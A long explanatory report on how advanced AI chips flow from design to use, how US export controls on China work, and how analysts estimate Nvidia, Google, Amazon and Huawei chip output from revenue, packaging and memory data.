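# Tracking advanced AI chips and their uses: what export-control monitoring can and cannot reveal

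## What is controlled, and what a monitor needs to know

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to train AI models and to run them once they are trained, which is called inference. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first built to draw video-game images. Google designs a different kind, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Both perform enormous numbers of multiplications and additions at once, which make up most of a neural network's arithmetic. Large AI developers use hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

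Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips, chiefly to keep them from China and its military. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Enforcement is difficult because a chip passes through half a dozen companies and several countries before anyone switches it on.

### From design to cloud customer

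Nvidia designs the H200, a chip in its Hopper family, but owns no chip factory. TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer, prints many copies of the circuit onto a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into processor dies. Nvidia knows what it ordered, and TSMC knows how many wafers it processed and what share of the dies work, but neither company publishes those figures.

To be useful for AI, a die needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. Only a few firms make HBM well. Advanced packaging, which TSMC calls CoWoS in its version, joins the die and memory into a finished chip. The memory makers and the packaging plant keep their own counts, which may not match the number of dies. A chipmaker short of HBM can have many dies but few finished chips, which is one reason estimates of Huawei's output vary so much.

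Firms such as Foxconn and Supermicro build the chips into servers, commonly eight H200s to a machine, and keep invoices and lists of serial numbers. When a server crosses a border, customs officers record the category of goods, value and declared destination, but usually not the model of chip inside. An exporter who needs a license also gives BIS the names of the buyer and the other parties. At the data center, the operator keeps an inventory and the power company meters its electricity use. If the operator rents the machines out, its customer accounts may be the only record of who was using them on a given day.

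Nobody has records of the whole chain of sales. Nvidia can count the chips it sold, but a distributor may resell the server that contains them, and the buyer may resell it again. Diversion, the movement of a lawfully sold chip to an unauthorized user or place, can happen at any of those handovers.

### Four questions

A monitor might be a government agency, an outside researcher or, one day, an inspector under a treaty. In each case there are four things to find out:

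1. How many chips exist?
2. Where are they?
3. Who uses them?
4. For what?

The questions get harder to answer as the list goes on. Chips and buildings are physical, so they leave traces in company accounts, trade data and power bills. A user's name is in someone's customer file, and the purpose may not be recorded anywhere.

Knowing where a chip is does not tell a monitor who uses it or for what. Suppose a leasing firm in Singapore buys a server with eight H200s and puts it in a Malaysian data center, and the company running the data center rents it by the month to a software firm in Shanghai. The leasing firm is the owner, the data center company is the operator, and the Shanghai firm is the end user. The Shanghai firm has remote access, meaning that its staff use the chips over a network. If they are training a translation model, that is the end use. If they run calculations for a missile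 designer the next month, the end use has changed even though the chips are still in the same place.

The published statistics have the same gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes about three-quarters of the performance of AI supercomputers to the United States and 15 percent to China, but these shares are by location, and customers elsewhere can rent many of the machines. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, therefore distinguishes the computing power developers use from what they own, as its *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains.

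### Counting chips and counting computing power

US export rules set their thresholds in total processing performance (TPP). The formula starts from the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which is one multiplication and one addition (hence the factor of two), and takes account of how long the numbers are:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (length of the numbers in bits)

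An H200 can do about 990 trillion such operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 990 × 8, or roughly 15,800. It is half as fast on 16-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation, license applicants must add up the TPP of all the chips in each item they want to export.

Researchers more often use the H100-equivalent (H100e), a unit equal to the 8-bit operations per second of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so one million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million H100e.

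A chip count can be a badly misleading measure of computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the H200 has over six times the processing power of the H20, a degraded chip that Nvidia made for China. So 600,000 H20s have less computing power than 100,000 H200s.

H100e also misses some differences between chips. An H200 counts as exactly one H100e because it has the same 8-bit speed as an H100, even though its memory is faster. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, points out that Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips improve most over Hopper chips when working with 4-bit numbers, a gain that an 8-bit unit doesn't capture. Peak figures can also overstate a chip's performance. Huawei's Ascend 910C has specifications close to the H100's, but McGuire cites a finding by researchers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek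 that it performs only 60 percent as well.

### The controls, from 2022 to January 2026

The October 2022 rule cut China off from chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) restates the official reason, which is that China could use the chips, and AI models trained on them, to develop weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. McGuire, a former US official, describes a broader goal of preserving the American lead in AI by making it hard for anyone in China to develop or run models at scale.

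To limit China's total computing power, BIS needs only a rough count of the chips that are in the country or accessible to its companies. To keep chips from the military, it has to know who is using them and for what, because the same H200 can run a shopping assistant or help design a missile.

Nvidia responded to the 2022 rule with versions of its chips for China that kept most of the processing power but had slower links between chips. In October 2023 BIS closed that route by basing the thresholds on processing performance. It also extended the license requirement to many more countries, and to companies anywhere that were headquartered in China or had a parent company there. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new limits. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the Trump administration made the H20 subject to a license too in April 2025, which stopped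 sales, and about three months later assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. By then the Chinese side had become reluctant, and Beijing refused imports of the H20.

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the far stronger H200 to China, and AMD its comparable MI325X, in return for a 25 percent cut for the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15, 2026. For chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, BIS now reviews license applications for China and Macau case by case instead of presuming denial. The change covers only exports from the United States, so H200s, which TSMC makes in Taiwan, have to pass through US territory first. This also lets the government collect its share as an import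 tariff, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, as Tom's Hardware's *Congressman accuses Nvidia, Trump of violating constitutional restrictions on GPU export fees* explains.

An exporter must show that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity from them. The other main conditions bear on what a monitor would want to know:

| Condition | What it bears on | Who supplies the evidence |
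|---|---|---|
| China and Macau receive at most half the computing power, in TPP, that US customers have received of the same product | How many | Exporter |
| An independent US laboratory tests a sample from every shipment before it leaves | Which chips | Laboratory |
| The application describes physical security at the receiving site | Where | Buyer, through the exporter |
| The buyer screens its customers, and the exporter lists intended remote users in or from China, Russia, Iran and five other places | Who | Buyer, through the exporter |
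| No military end use or end user, no weapons of mass destruction, and no remote access for organizations on the Entity List (the BIS list of organizations that need a license for controlled US goods) | Who and for what | Exporter |

The laboratory test is the only step that requires an independent person to examine the hardware, and it takes place before the chips leave the country. All information about users and purposes starts as a statement by a company that wants the sale to go through. BIS undertook to confirm these statements routinely, by any method it thinks appropriate, but the rule does not require anyone to inspect the chips after they arrive. Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the prospective buyers, commented on the draft conditions through Nvidia, according to a congressional summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says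 Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department changed anything as a result.

### What the H200 rule led to

BIS approved far more chips than China received. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies applied to send 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved chips include 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the approved chips. Being on that list does not in itself block a sale, because BIS applies its own definition of a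 military end user.

In May 2026, ten Chinese firms had US clearance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, but none had received any. They had held back after guidance from their own government, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200 AI*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress of "minimal exports" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent had received chips by August, on terms that kept most of each company's allowance outside the mainland.

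In November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting import approval from Beijing, and another source said that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to late October and was no longer shipping them, but she did not say why.

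The sales figure and the Hong Kong figure are hard to reconcile. According to the CNA article, an eight-chip H200 server cost around $300,000 in mainland China in late 2025, or a little under $40,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 64,000 chips. That is consistent with several companies getting 10,000 each, but it is only about a tenth of the reported stockpile. Even at half the price, it would be only about a fifth. Nvidia may have booked the Hong Kong chips in another quarter or not yet counted them as sold, or the sources may have been wrong, but the published figures are not enough to tell which.

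Even less is known about the chips that did arrive. According to Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, Teter told lawmakers that he knew of no checks by Nvidia on any H200 after shipment to China (The New Republic, *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*). Meeks is a political opponent describing a closed hearing, and his account concerns Nvidia's checks, not the government's.

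The US government is tightening controls again. A November 2026 BIS rule began to limit Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defense bill. The act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

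### Whether the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Critics have said from the start that the controls help the firms they are supposed to hold back. In a comment to BIS on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that shutting out American chipmakers helps their Chinese competitors. A Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia buys from Huawei, and its money pays for Huawei's next design. Its engineers also write software for Huawei's chips, which makes it harder to switch back. Kessler made a similar argument for the H200 rule, saying in a BIS statement that controlled sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

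McGuire replies that Huawei is short of modern chipmaking equipment, not customers. Separate controls deny that equipment to Chinese factories, so Huawei's output stays at a few percent of Nvidia's in computing power. He estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce in any year before 2028 or 2029.

Since January, the Chinese government has kept out most of the H200s that Washington allowed to be sold, partly to steer companies toward domestic processors. This complicates the case made by critics of the controls, because selling H200s evidently does not by itself win back the market. The critics may well be right that four years of controls taught Beijing not to rely on American supply. But domestic chips have not yet filled the gap. By the end of October, the unofficial price of an H200 server in mainland China had tripled in a year,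 to about $900,000.

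## Nvidia: counting chips from sales and components

Nvidia does not publish how many AI chips it makes, but it must report its revenue every quarter. Journalists and analysts know roughly what its chips sell for, so an outsider can estimate the number sold by dividing revenue by price. Epoch AI has done this for every quarter since the start of 2022. It also compares the result with the supply of parts, since each finished chip uses a fairly predictable amount of factory capacity.

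### Dividing revenue by price

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data starts from a line in Nvidia's accounts called Compute, which covers AI chips and the servers Nvidia builds around them, but not cables and switches. It came to $102.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, which ran from February 2024 to January 2025. A few percent of that was software and cloud services.

The next step is to split the revenue by product. Nvidia gives no regular breakdown, but its executives disclose a good deal when they discuss earnings. They said that sales of the new Blackwell generation were $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70 percent of Compute revenue in the next quarter. The H20, the degraded chip for China, brought in about 13 percent while Nvidia could sell it. Nearly all the rest in that fiscal year came from the H100 and H200.

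Prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia negotiates with its large customers. Reports of what an H100 cost in 2024 ran from $20,000 to $40,000. Some of that spread comes from confusing the price of a chip with the price of a complete server divided by the number of chips in it. The best clue is Jensen Huang's disclosure in late 2025 that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China for $100 billion, an average of $25,000 each. Epoch AI uses a range of $25,000 to $32,000 for 2024.

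Epoch AI then repeats the division many times, drawing a different price and product split from the ranges each time. The spread of the results gives a 90 percent interval. For the last quarter of 2024, it estimates that Nvidia sold 681,000 H100s and H200s, with an interval of 580,000 to 797,000.

A simplified version of the calculation for fiscal 2025 fits in a small table. It subtracts 2.5 percent from Compute revenue to account for software and cloud services, then subtracts revenue from the other two products and assigns the remainder to the H100 and H200.

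| Product | Revenue | Price per chip (range) | Chips (range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 | $75.4 billion | $28,200 ($25,000–32,000) | 2.7 million (2.4–3.0 million) |
| H20 | $13.3 billion | $12,200 ($10,000–15,000) | 1.1 million (0.9–1.3 million) |
| Blackwell | $11 billion | $37,000 ($33,000–42,000) | 0.3 million (0.26–0.33 million) |

That makes about 4.1 million chips. The full model's figure for calendar 2024 is 3.8 million. The difference arises mostly because Nvidia's fiscal year includes January 2025, when Blackwell sales were rising fast.

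The count covers chips that Nvidia sold to any buyer. If a buyer later smuggles an H100 into China, the chip remains in the total as an ordinary sale to its first buyer.

### Working back from the factory

The upstream check uses three inputs: the advanced logic wafers from which TSMC cuts processor dies, TSMC's CoWoS packaging, and HBM. Packaging also takes place on silicon wafers, each of which carries the wiring for a couple of dozen chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its components data converts a number of chips into the parts they used up:

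Logic wafers = chips ÷ (dies per wafer × share of dies that work × share that survive packaging)

Packaging wafers = chips ÷ (chips per packaging wafer × share that survive packaging)

Spending on HBM = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ share that survive packaging

Each Blackwell chip needs two dies instead of one. All three formulas include packaging losses because when packaging fails, the die and memory are lost too. Between 95 and 99 percent of Hopper chips survive packaging, and somewhat fewer Blackwell chips do. Dies fail much more often. Typically 50 to 85 percent of the dies on an advanced wafer work, and the share falls as the die gets bigger.

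The other half of the check is an estimate of how much of each part the world produced. For logic, Epoch AI divides TSMC's reported revenue from each type of wafer by an assumed price. If 3-nanometer wafers, one of TSMC's newer types, sell for $20,000 each, then $8 billion of revenue from them in the last quarter of 2025 means TSMC sold 400,000. For packaging, Epoch AI uses analysts' reports, which put capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and nearly double that a year later. For memory, it combines the revenues of SK Hynix and Micron with estimates of their market shares.

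Nvidia's chips are packaged about eight weeks before they are sold, so many of those sold in early 2025 were packaged in 2024. Shifting the quarterly sales by that lag, and adding the chips that Nvidia packaged in 2024 but then could not sell (mostly H20s), gives a 2024 output of roughly 4.6 million chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 packaging wafers that year, which implies a little over 24 chips per wafer. JP Morgan's analysts put the figure at 192,000 wafers. At the same number of chips per wafer, that would be 4.7 million chips, less than 3 percent more than the count from sales.

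The agreement is encouraging, but even if both wafer estimates are right, the figure for chips per wafer could be wrong. JP Morgan has not published its method. Its analysts follow Nvidia's revenue closely, so their estimate may not be fully independent of revenue data.

A cleaner test became possible when the US government blocked H20 exports in April 2025 and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of unsold H20s. Companies value inventory at what it cost to make, so this estimate didn't depend on the selling price. Dividing the $1.9 billion by an estimated manufacturing cost of around $3,000 per chip gave 600,000 to 700,000 chips, which matched independent reports of how many H20s the ban had left unsold.

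### Packaging and memory were the bottleneck

Four American companies (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) design most of the world's AI chips. In 2025 they used nearly all of two of the components and very little of the third:

| Component | Share used by the four designers in 2025 | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 90% | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron |
| CoWoS packaging | about 87% | TSMC |
| Advanced logic wafers | about 10% | TSMC, for the most part |

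Packaging ran short first. The four designers took 98 percent of it in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 percent the next quarter. TSMC then expanded its plants, and memory became the tighter limit, with the same companies taking 97 percent of it by the end of 2025. Logic was in demand too, but phones and laptops use most of it, and as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) points out, AI chip designers that wanted more could outbid the other customers. They could not get more packaging this way until TSMC built more capacity. Logic may become a more serious limit as Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to TSMC's 3-nanometer process and AI chips take a larger share of the advanced wafers.

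Such a bottleneck makes AI chips easier to count. AI chips use 90 percent of the memory, so if an estimate of the world's memory output is 5 percent too low, the estimate for AI chips will also be off by around 5 percent. They use only 10 percent of logic wafers, so an error of 5 percent of world output would equal half of their use, which is too large for a reliable count. Scarcity also limits how many chips could have gone uncounted. If Nvidia had made a fifth more chips than its revenue implies in late 2024, TSMC would have needed packaging lines that no analyst had noticed.

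Counting chips this way also requires records from only a few companies. A government with access to the records of TSMC and three memory makers would know, to within a few percent, how many advanced AI chips had been made outside China, but not who bought them.

The leftovers can also be informative. In the last quarter of 2024, more than a third of the world's HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, went to someone other than the four designers. Reports at the time said that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before new US controls took effect at the end of December. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in December alone. In the next quarter, the unexplained share fell to 15 percent. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the components data cautions against reading too much into a single quarter, since a leftover can also come from unused capacity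 or errors in the model. But this one was large, and its timing matched the reported stockpiling. Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei were the obvious customers for the memory.

Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* also suggests a way to test the condition in the January 2026 rule that H200 sales to China must not take factory capacity from American customers. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of HBM, and a B300, the stronger of Nvidia's two main Blackwell chips, has 288. A million new H200s would therefore use as much memory as about 490,000 B300s. But Nvidia reportedly had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, and selling those would use no new memory. The answer therefore depends on whether the exported chips come from stock, which people outside Nvidia can only guess.

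### Comparing the estimates with company figures

Chip companies occasionally announce how many chips they have sold or installed, which allows a direct test.

| Chip | Estimate | Company's figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper (H100 and H200), to October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4 million | 8% too high |
| Nvidia Blackwell, to October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3 million | 15% too low |
| Amazon Trainium2, to the end of 2025 (first estimate) | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 79% too high |

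The Hopper result is only a partial test of the model, because the model's prices were partly fitted to Huang's disclosure. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 its staff found a bug that made prices too high. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Huang's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, which left the total almost unchanged. The model still puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion, well above Huang's $100 billion. At his average price of $25,000, the model's revenue would mean about 5 million chips.

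Blackwell is the fairer test of the model, and its estimate there was too low. Nvidia may have sold more of the cheaper Blackwell versions than Epoch AI assumed, or the assumed prices may be too high. Huang's slide gave the figure as 6 million GPUs, which is 3 million chips, because he counted each of the two dies in a Blackwell chip as a separate GPU. A reader who missed the small print would have counted twice as many chips as Nvidia reported.

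The method works less well for companies that design chips for their own use, because they have no sales revenue to divide by a chip price. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, which finishes the design and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI first estimates how much of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from Google, which was probably about $12 billion of $20 billion in 2025. It then estimates the price of a chip from the cost of its parts. A TPUv7 costs Broadcom an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and Broadcom probably keeps 50 to 65 percent of the selling price as gross profit, so Google pays somewhere between $9,800 and $14,700 per chip.

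The total also depends on which version of the TPU Google was buying in each quarter. When Epoch AI revised its assumptions in January 2026, partly because experts thought Google had switched to newer versions faster, its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5 percent, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36 percent. Broadcom's revenue is also getting harder to divide by customer. Broadcom used to make custom AI chips mainly for Google and Meta. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reported that by September 2026 it was also supplying TPUs for Anthropic, and CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that it had begun shipping OpenAI's first chip.

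The worst estimate was for Amazon's Trainium2. In *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, You, Somala and Edelman (2025) estimated that two large data centers Amazon had built for the AI developer Anthropic held 1.3 million chips. They guessed that this was about half of all Trainium2s and arrived at a total of 2.5 million. They noted in the dataset that they were relatively confident the total was above 2 million. In February 2026 Amazon disclosed that it had 1.4 million.

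An estimate based on components had come much closer. A year before Amazon's disclosure, Morgan Stanley's analysts had forecast 1.1 million Trainium2s for 2025 from how TSMC was dividing up its packaging capacity. That forecast had seemed too low to You and colleagues. Epoch AI now attributes 1.1 million to 2025 and 300,000 to 2024.

SemiAnalysis also has contacts among suppliers, which help it track chips of this kind. In August 2025, two months before Google and Anthropic confirmed their deal, it told clients that TPU orders had jumped because Google was going to sell the chips to outside customers.

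An outsider can probably estimate Nvidia's total chip count to within 15 or 20 percent. For particular chips and quarters, Epoch AI says the top of most of its intervals is about twice the bottom. The error can be larger for a company that publishes less than Nvidia, as Trainium2 shows.

### How many chips are running

Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, including more than 13 million from Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were running, because data centers have to install chips before using them. CoreWeave, a cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Nvidia may also book a sale when a chip goes to a server assembler, well before a cloud company receives it.

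About 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025 if chips enter use one quarter after sale, or 12 million if they take two quarters. The difference is large because the industry is growing so fast that a large share of all chips ever sold is only a few months old.

The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the total sold would reach around 50 million H100e by the end of 2026. Nvidia accounts for most of the total, but Google's TPUs are catching up. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a combined computing power of 2 million H100e, twice that of the previous quarter.

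### Who owns them, and who uses them

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 percent of this computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI bases its ownership figures for Nvidia's chips on analysts' estimates of how much each company buys. It checks these against the companies' reported capital spending and allows for the discounts that the largest customers get.

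Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) warns that its figures track ownership, not usage. OpenAI, for example, used between 10 and 15 percent of the world's running AI computing power at the end of 2025, but it would hardly appear in a list of owners because it rents nearly all its chips from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave.

Ownership data also doesn't show what chips are used for or who uses them. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI rented, but it uses many of those chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see on Instagram. Google owned about 5 million, and about half of its AI computing power goes to its cloud business, whose users include outside customers. In 2026 the developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data center in Memphis, with around 300,000 H100e, to its competitor Anthropic. The chips' owner and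 location stayed the same, so neither sales data nor ownership data would show any change.

Researchers need other evidence to find out what AI developers use, and they have it for OpenAI. The company disclosed that its data centers had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI used that figure and the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling to estimate that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e, with an interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing gives 1.64 million. The estimates are close, but both depend on figures that OpenAI announced or reporters obtained. A company that wanted to hide its use of rented chips would not publish its power capacity, and few reporters would investigate a small company.

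### What Nvidia can see

Nvidia does not need to estimate most of this. It knows how many chips of each model it has shipped and what each customer paid and when, and its serial numbers can tie an individual chip to an order. If the US government had those records, it could count the chips sold directly instead of estimating the number from revenue.

It would still not show where many chips went after the first delivery. By one 2023 estimate, only about a fifth of Nvidia's data center revenue came from complete H100 servers. Companies such as Dell and Supermicro assembled or sold the rest, so Nvidia's shipping papers presumably list an assembly plant as the address for many chips.

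Nvidia seems to know something about who rents its chips. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, it said that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia did not name the company or give the number of chips, but OpenAI describes itself in those words, and Epoch AI thinks it is very likely the company.

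## Huawei: counting chips when the maker discloses little

Huawei's Ascend processors are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Huawei publishes their specifications and a roadmap of future models, but not how many it makes or what it earns from them, so an outsider can't divide revenue by price as Epoch AI does for Nvidia. Analysts instead estimate production from the supply of processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei now gets the dies mainly from SMIC, China's leading chip foundry. Much of the supply so far has come through channels that US rules were meant to close, so analysts have to estimate some quantities that the people involved had reason to hide.

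### From wafers and memory to finished chips

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, has two dies and 128 gigabytes of HBM, which is eight stacks of the kind Huawei had in stock. The older 910B has one die and half the memory. Since a chip needs both parts, there are two calculations, and the lower result is the estimate:

Chips from dies = (wafers × Ascend's share × dies per wafer × yield + dies in stock) ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

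Chips from memory = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip × packaging yield

Yield is the share of dies that work, and packaging yield is the share of chips that survive packaging.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, SemiAnalysis, 2025) forecasts that in 2026 SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month and Ascend will need at most 20,000 of them, or 240,000 a year. A 910C die measures about 665 square millimeters, so around 80 fit on a wafer. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports of yields below 50 percent at SMIC, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. At a 50 percent yield, 240,000 wafers would produce 9.6 million working dies. With two dies per chip and a packaging yield of 80 percent, that would make about 3.8 million 910Cs.

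The memory calculation gives a far smaller number. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run out of foreign HBM by the end of 2025 and CXMT, China's largest maker of memory chips, to produce about 2 million stacks in 2026. At eight per chip, that is enough for 250,000 910Cs before packaging losses. Their published forecast was 250,000 to 300,000.

A much lower yield at SMIC would not change this result. Yield falls steeply with die size. In Epoch AI's example, if 70 percent of 137-square-millimeter smartphone dies work, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimeter dies will. At the same defect rate, about 18 percent of 910C dies would work, and SMIC could supply 1.4 million chips instead of 3.8 million. That is still more than five times the number of chips for which there is enough memory.

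In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million Ascends that year, at least five times the earlier forecast. The two sets of figures differ almost entirely in where the memory comes from:

| Source of memory for 2026 | Chips, Patel and colleagues (September 2025) | Chips, Epoch AI (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made HBM | 250,000–300,000 | 240,000 |
| Stockpiled foreign HBM | none left | 280,000 |
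| Smuggled HBM | not counted | 230,000 |
| Other, slower memory | not counted | 750,000 |
| Total | 250,000–300,000 | 1.5 million |

The estimates nearly agree about Chinese-made HBM, and they start from the same stockpile of 13 million stacks that Chinese firms bought before US controls on HBM took effect at the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent of this stockpile reached Huawei. It then subtracts the memory used in about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, allows for packaging losses, and finds enough left for 280,000 more 910Cs.

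The smuggling figure is much weaker. Two distributors of Samsung memory, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly sold restricted HBM to China. Epoch AI treats any revenue above their normal level as smuggling and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte to estimate the volume. It calls the result highly speculative. Patel and colleagues, who had exposed the trade, thought it had stopped by September 2025, because the distributors' revenue had returned to normal.

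The largest row depends on Huawei's decision to build the Ascend 950PR around the slower memory found in phones and graphics cards, as reported by Epoch AI. Patel and colleagues had considered this memory and dismissed it as unsuitable for leading AI models. The chip handles the first stage of inference, when a model processes the user's request. This stage takes a lot of arithmetic but moves less data to and from memory than generating the answer does. The figure of 750,000 comes from a press report of Huawei's plans.

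Huawei describes the 950PR's memory as a proprietary form of HBM. Epoch AI doubts this because the memory is only half as fast as the 910C's, and because a purported photograph of the chip shows the memory too far from the dies to be HBM. The amount of HBM required also supports Epoch AI's view. If each chip has 112 gigabytes, as on Huawei's Atlas 350 card, 750,000 chips would need the equivalent of more than 5 million of the stockpiled stacks, over twice what Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in the whole year.

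### Nearly three million dies from TSMC

The "dies in stock" in the formula came largely from TSMC, which US rules bar from making chips for Huawei. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. But it made chips for Sophgo, a Chinese design company, and Sophgo's design matched a die in the Ascend 910B.

The connection came to light in October 2024, after TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took a 910B apart and found a TSMC die. According to Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024), a Taiwanese official told AFP that TSMC discovered on October 11 that a customer's chips had reached Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to the customer and notified the American and Taiwanese governments. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei, but the US government added Sophgo to the Entity List in January 2025.

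Lennart Heim, then a RAND researcher, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million dies to the design (Claims Journal, 2025). Patel and colleagues estimate that more than 2.9 million reached Huawei. Other estimates start at 2 million. Blablová and Rahman refer to several shell companies rather than one. Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million, or about $170 per die. Two people told Reuters that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more, which fits the legal maximum of twice the value of the transactions. By April 2025, the Commerce Department had taken no public action against TSMC.

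Huawei's stock of TSMC dies makes it hard to judge what SMIC can produce. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain between 2 and 2.2 million dies in total. Even if Huawei lost a fifth of the TSMC dies in packaging, the rest could have supplied every Ascend shipped in both years.

McGuire suspects that this is close to what happened. Huawei's roadmap shows its 2026 chips with less processing power than the 910C, which he takes as a sign that SMIC made few 910C dies or none. Patel and colleagues think that by 2025 SMIC was making enough dies for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but that Huawei lacked the memory to finish them all. Epoch AI explains the weaker chip as a way to improve yield. Huawei shrank each die from about 665 to 400 square millimeters, so more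 of them fit on a wafer and a larger share of them work. Even at the pessimistic defect rate in the smartphone example, SMIC would need less than a tenth of its advanced capacity to make the dies for every Ascend 950 in Epoch AI's estimate.

TSMC knew who had placed the order, but not who would end up with the dies. Heim argued that TSMC should have refused anyway, because the design was plainly for AI and the customer was Chinese. That seems fair for this order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why other orders can be much harder to judge. A contract may forbid the foundry to analyze the customer's design file, and even with the file it is difficult to work out how fast the chip will be. The customer can also have another firm package several modest dies into one powerful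 chip.

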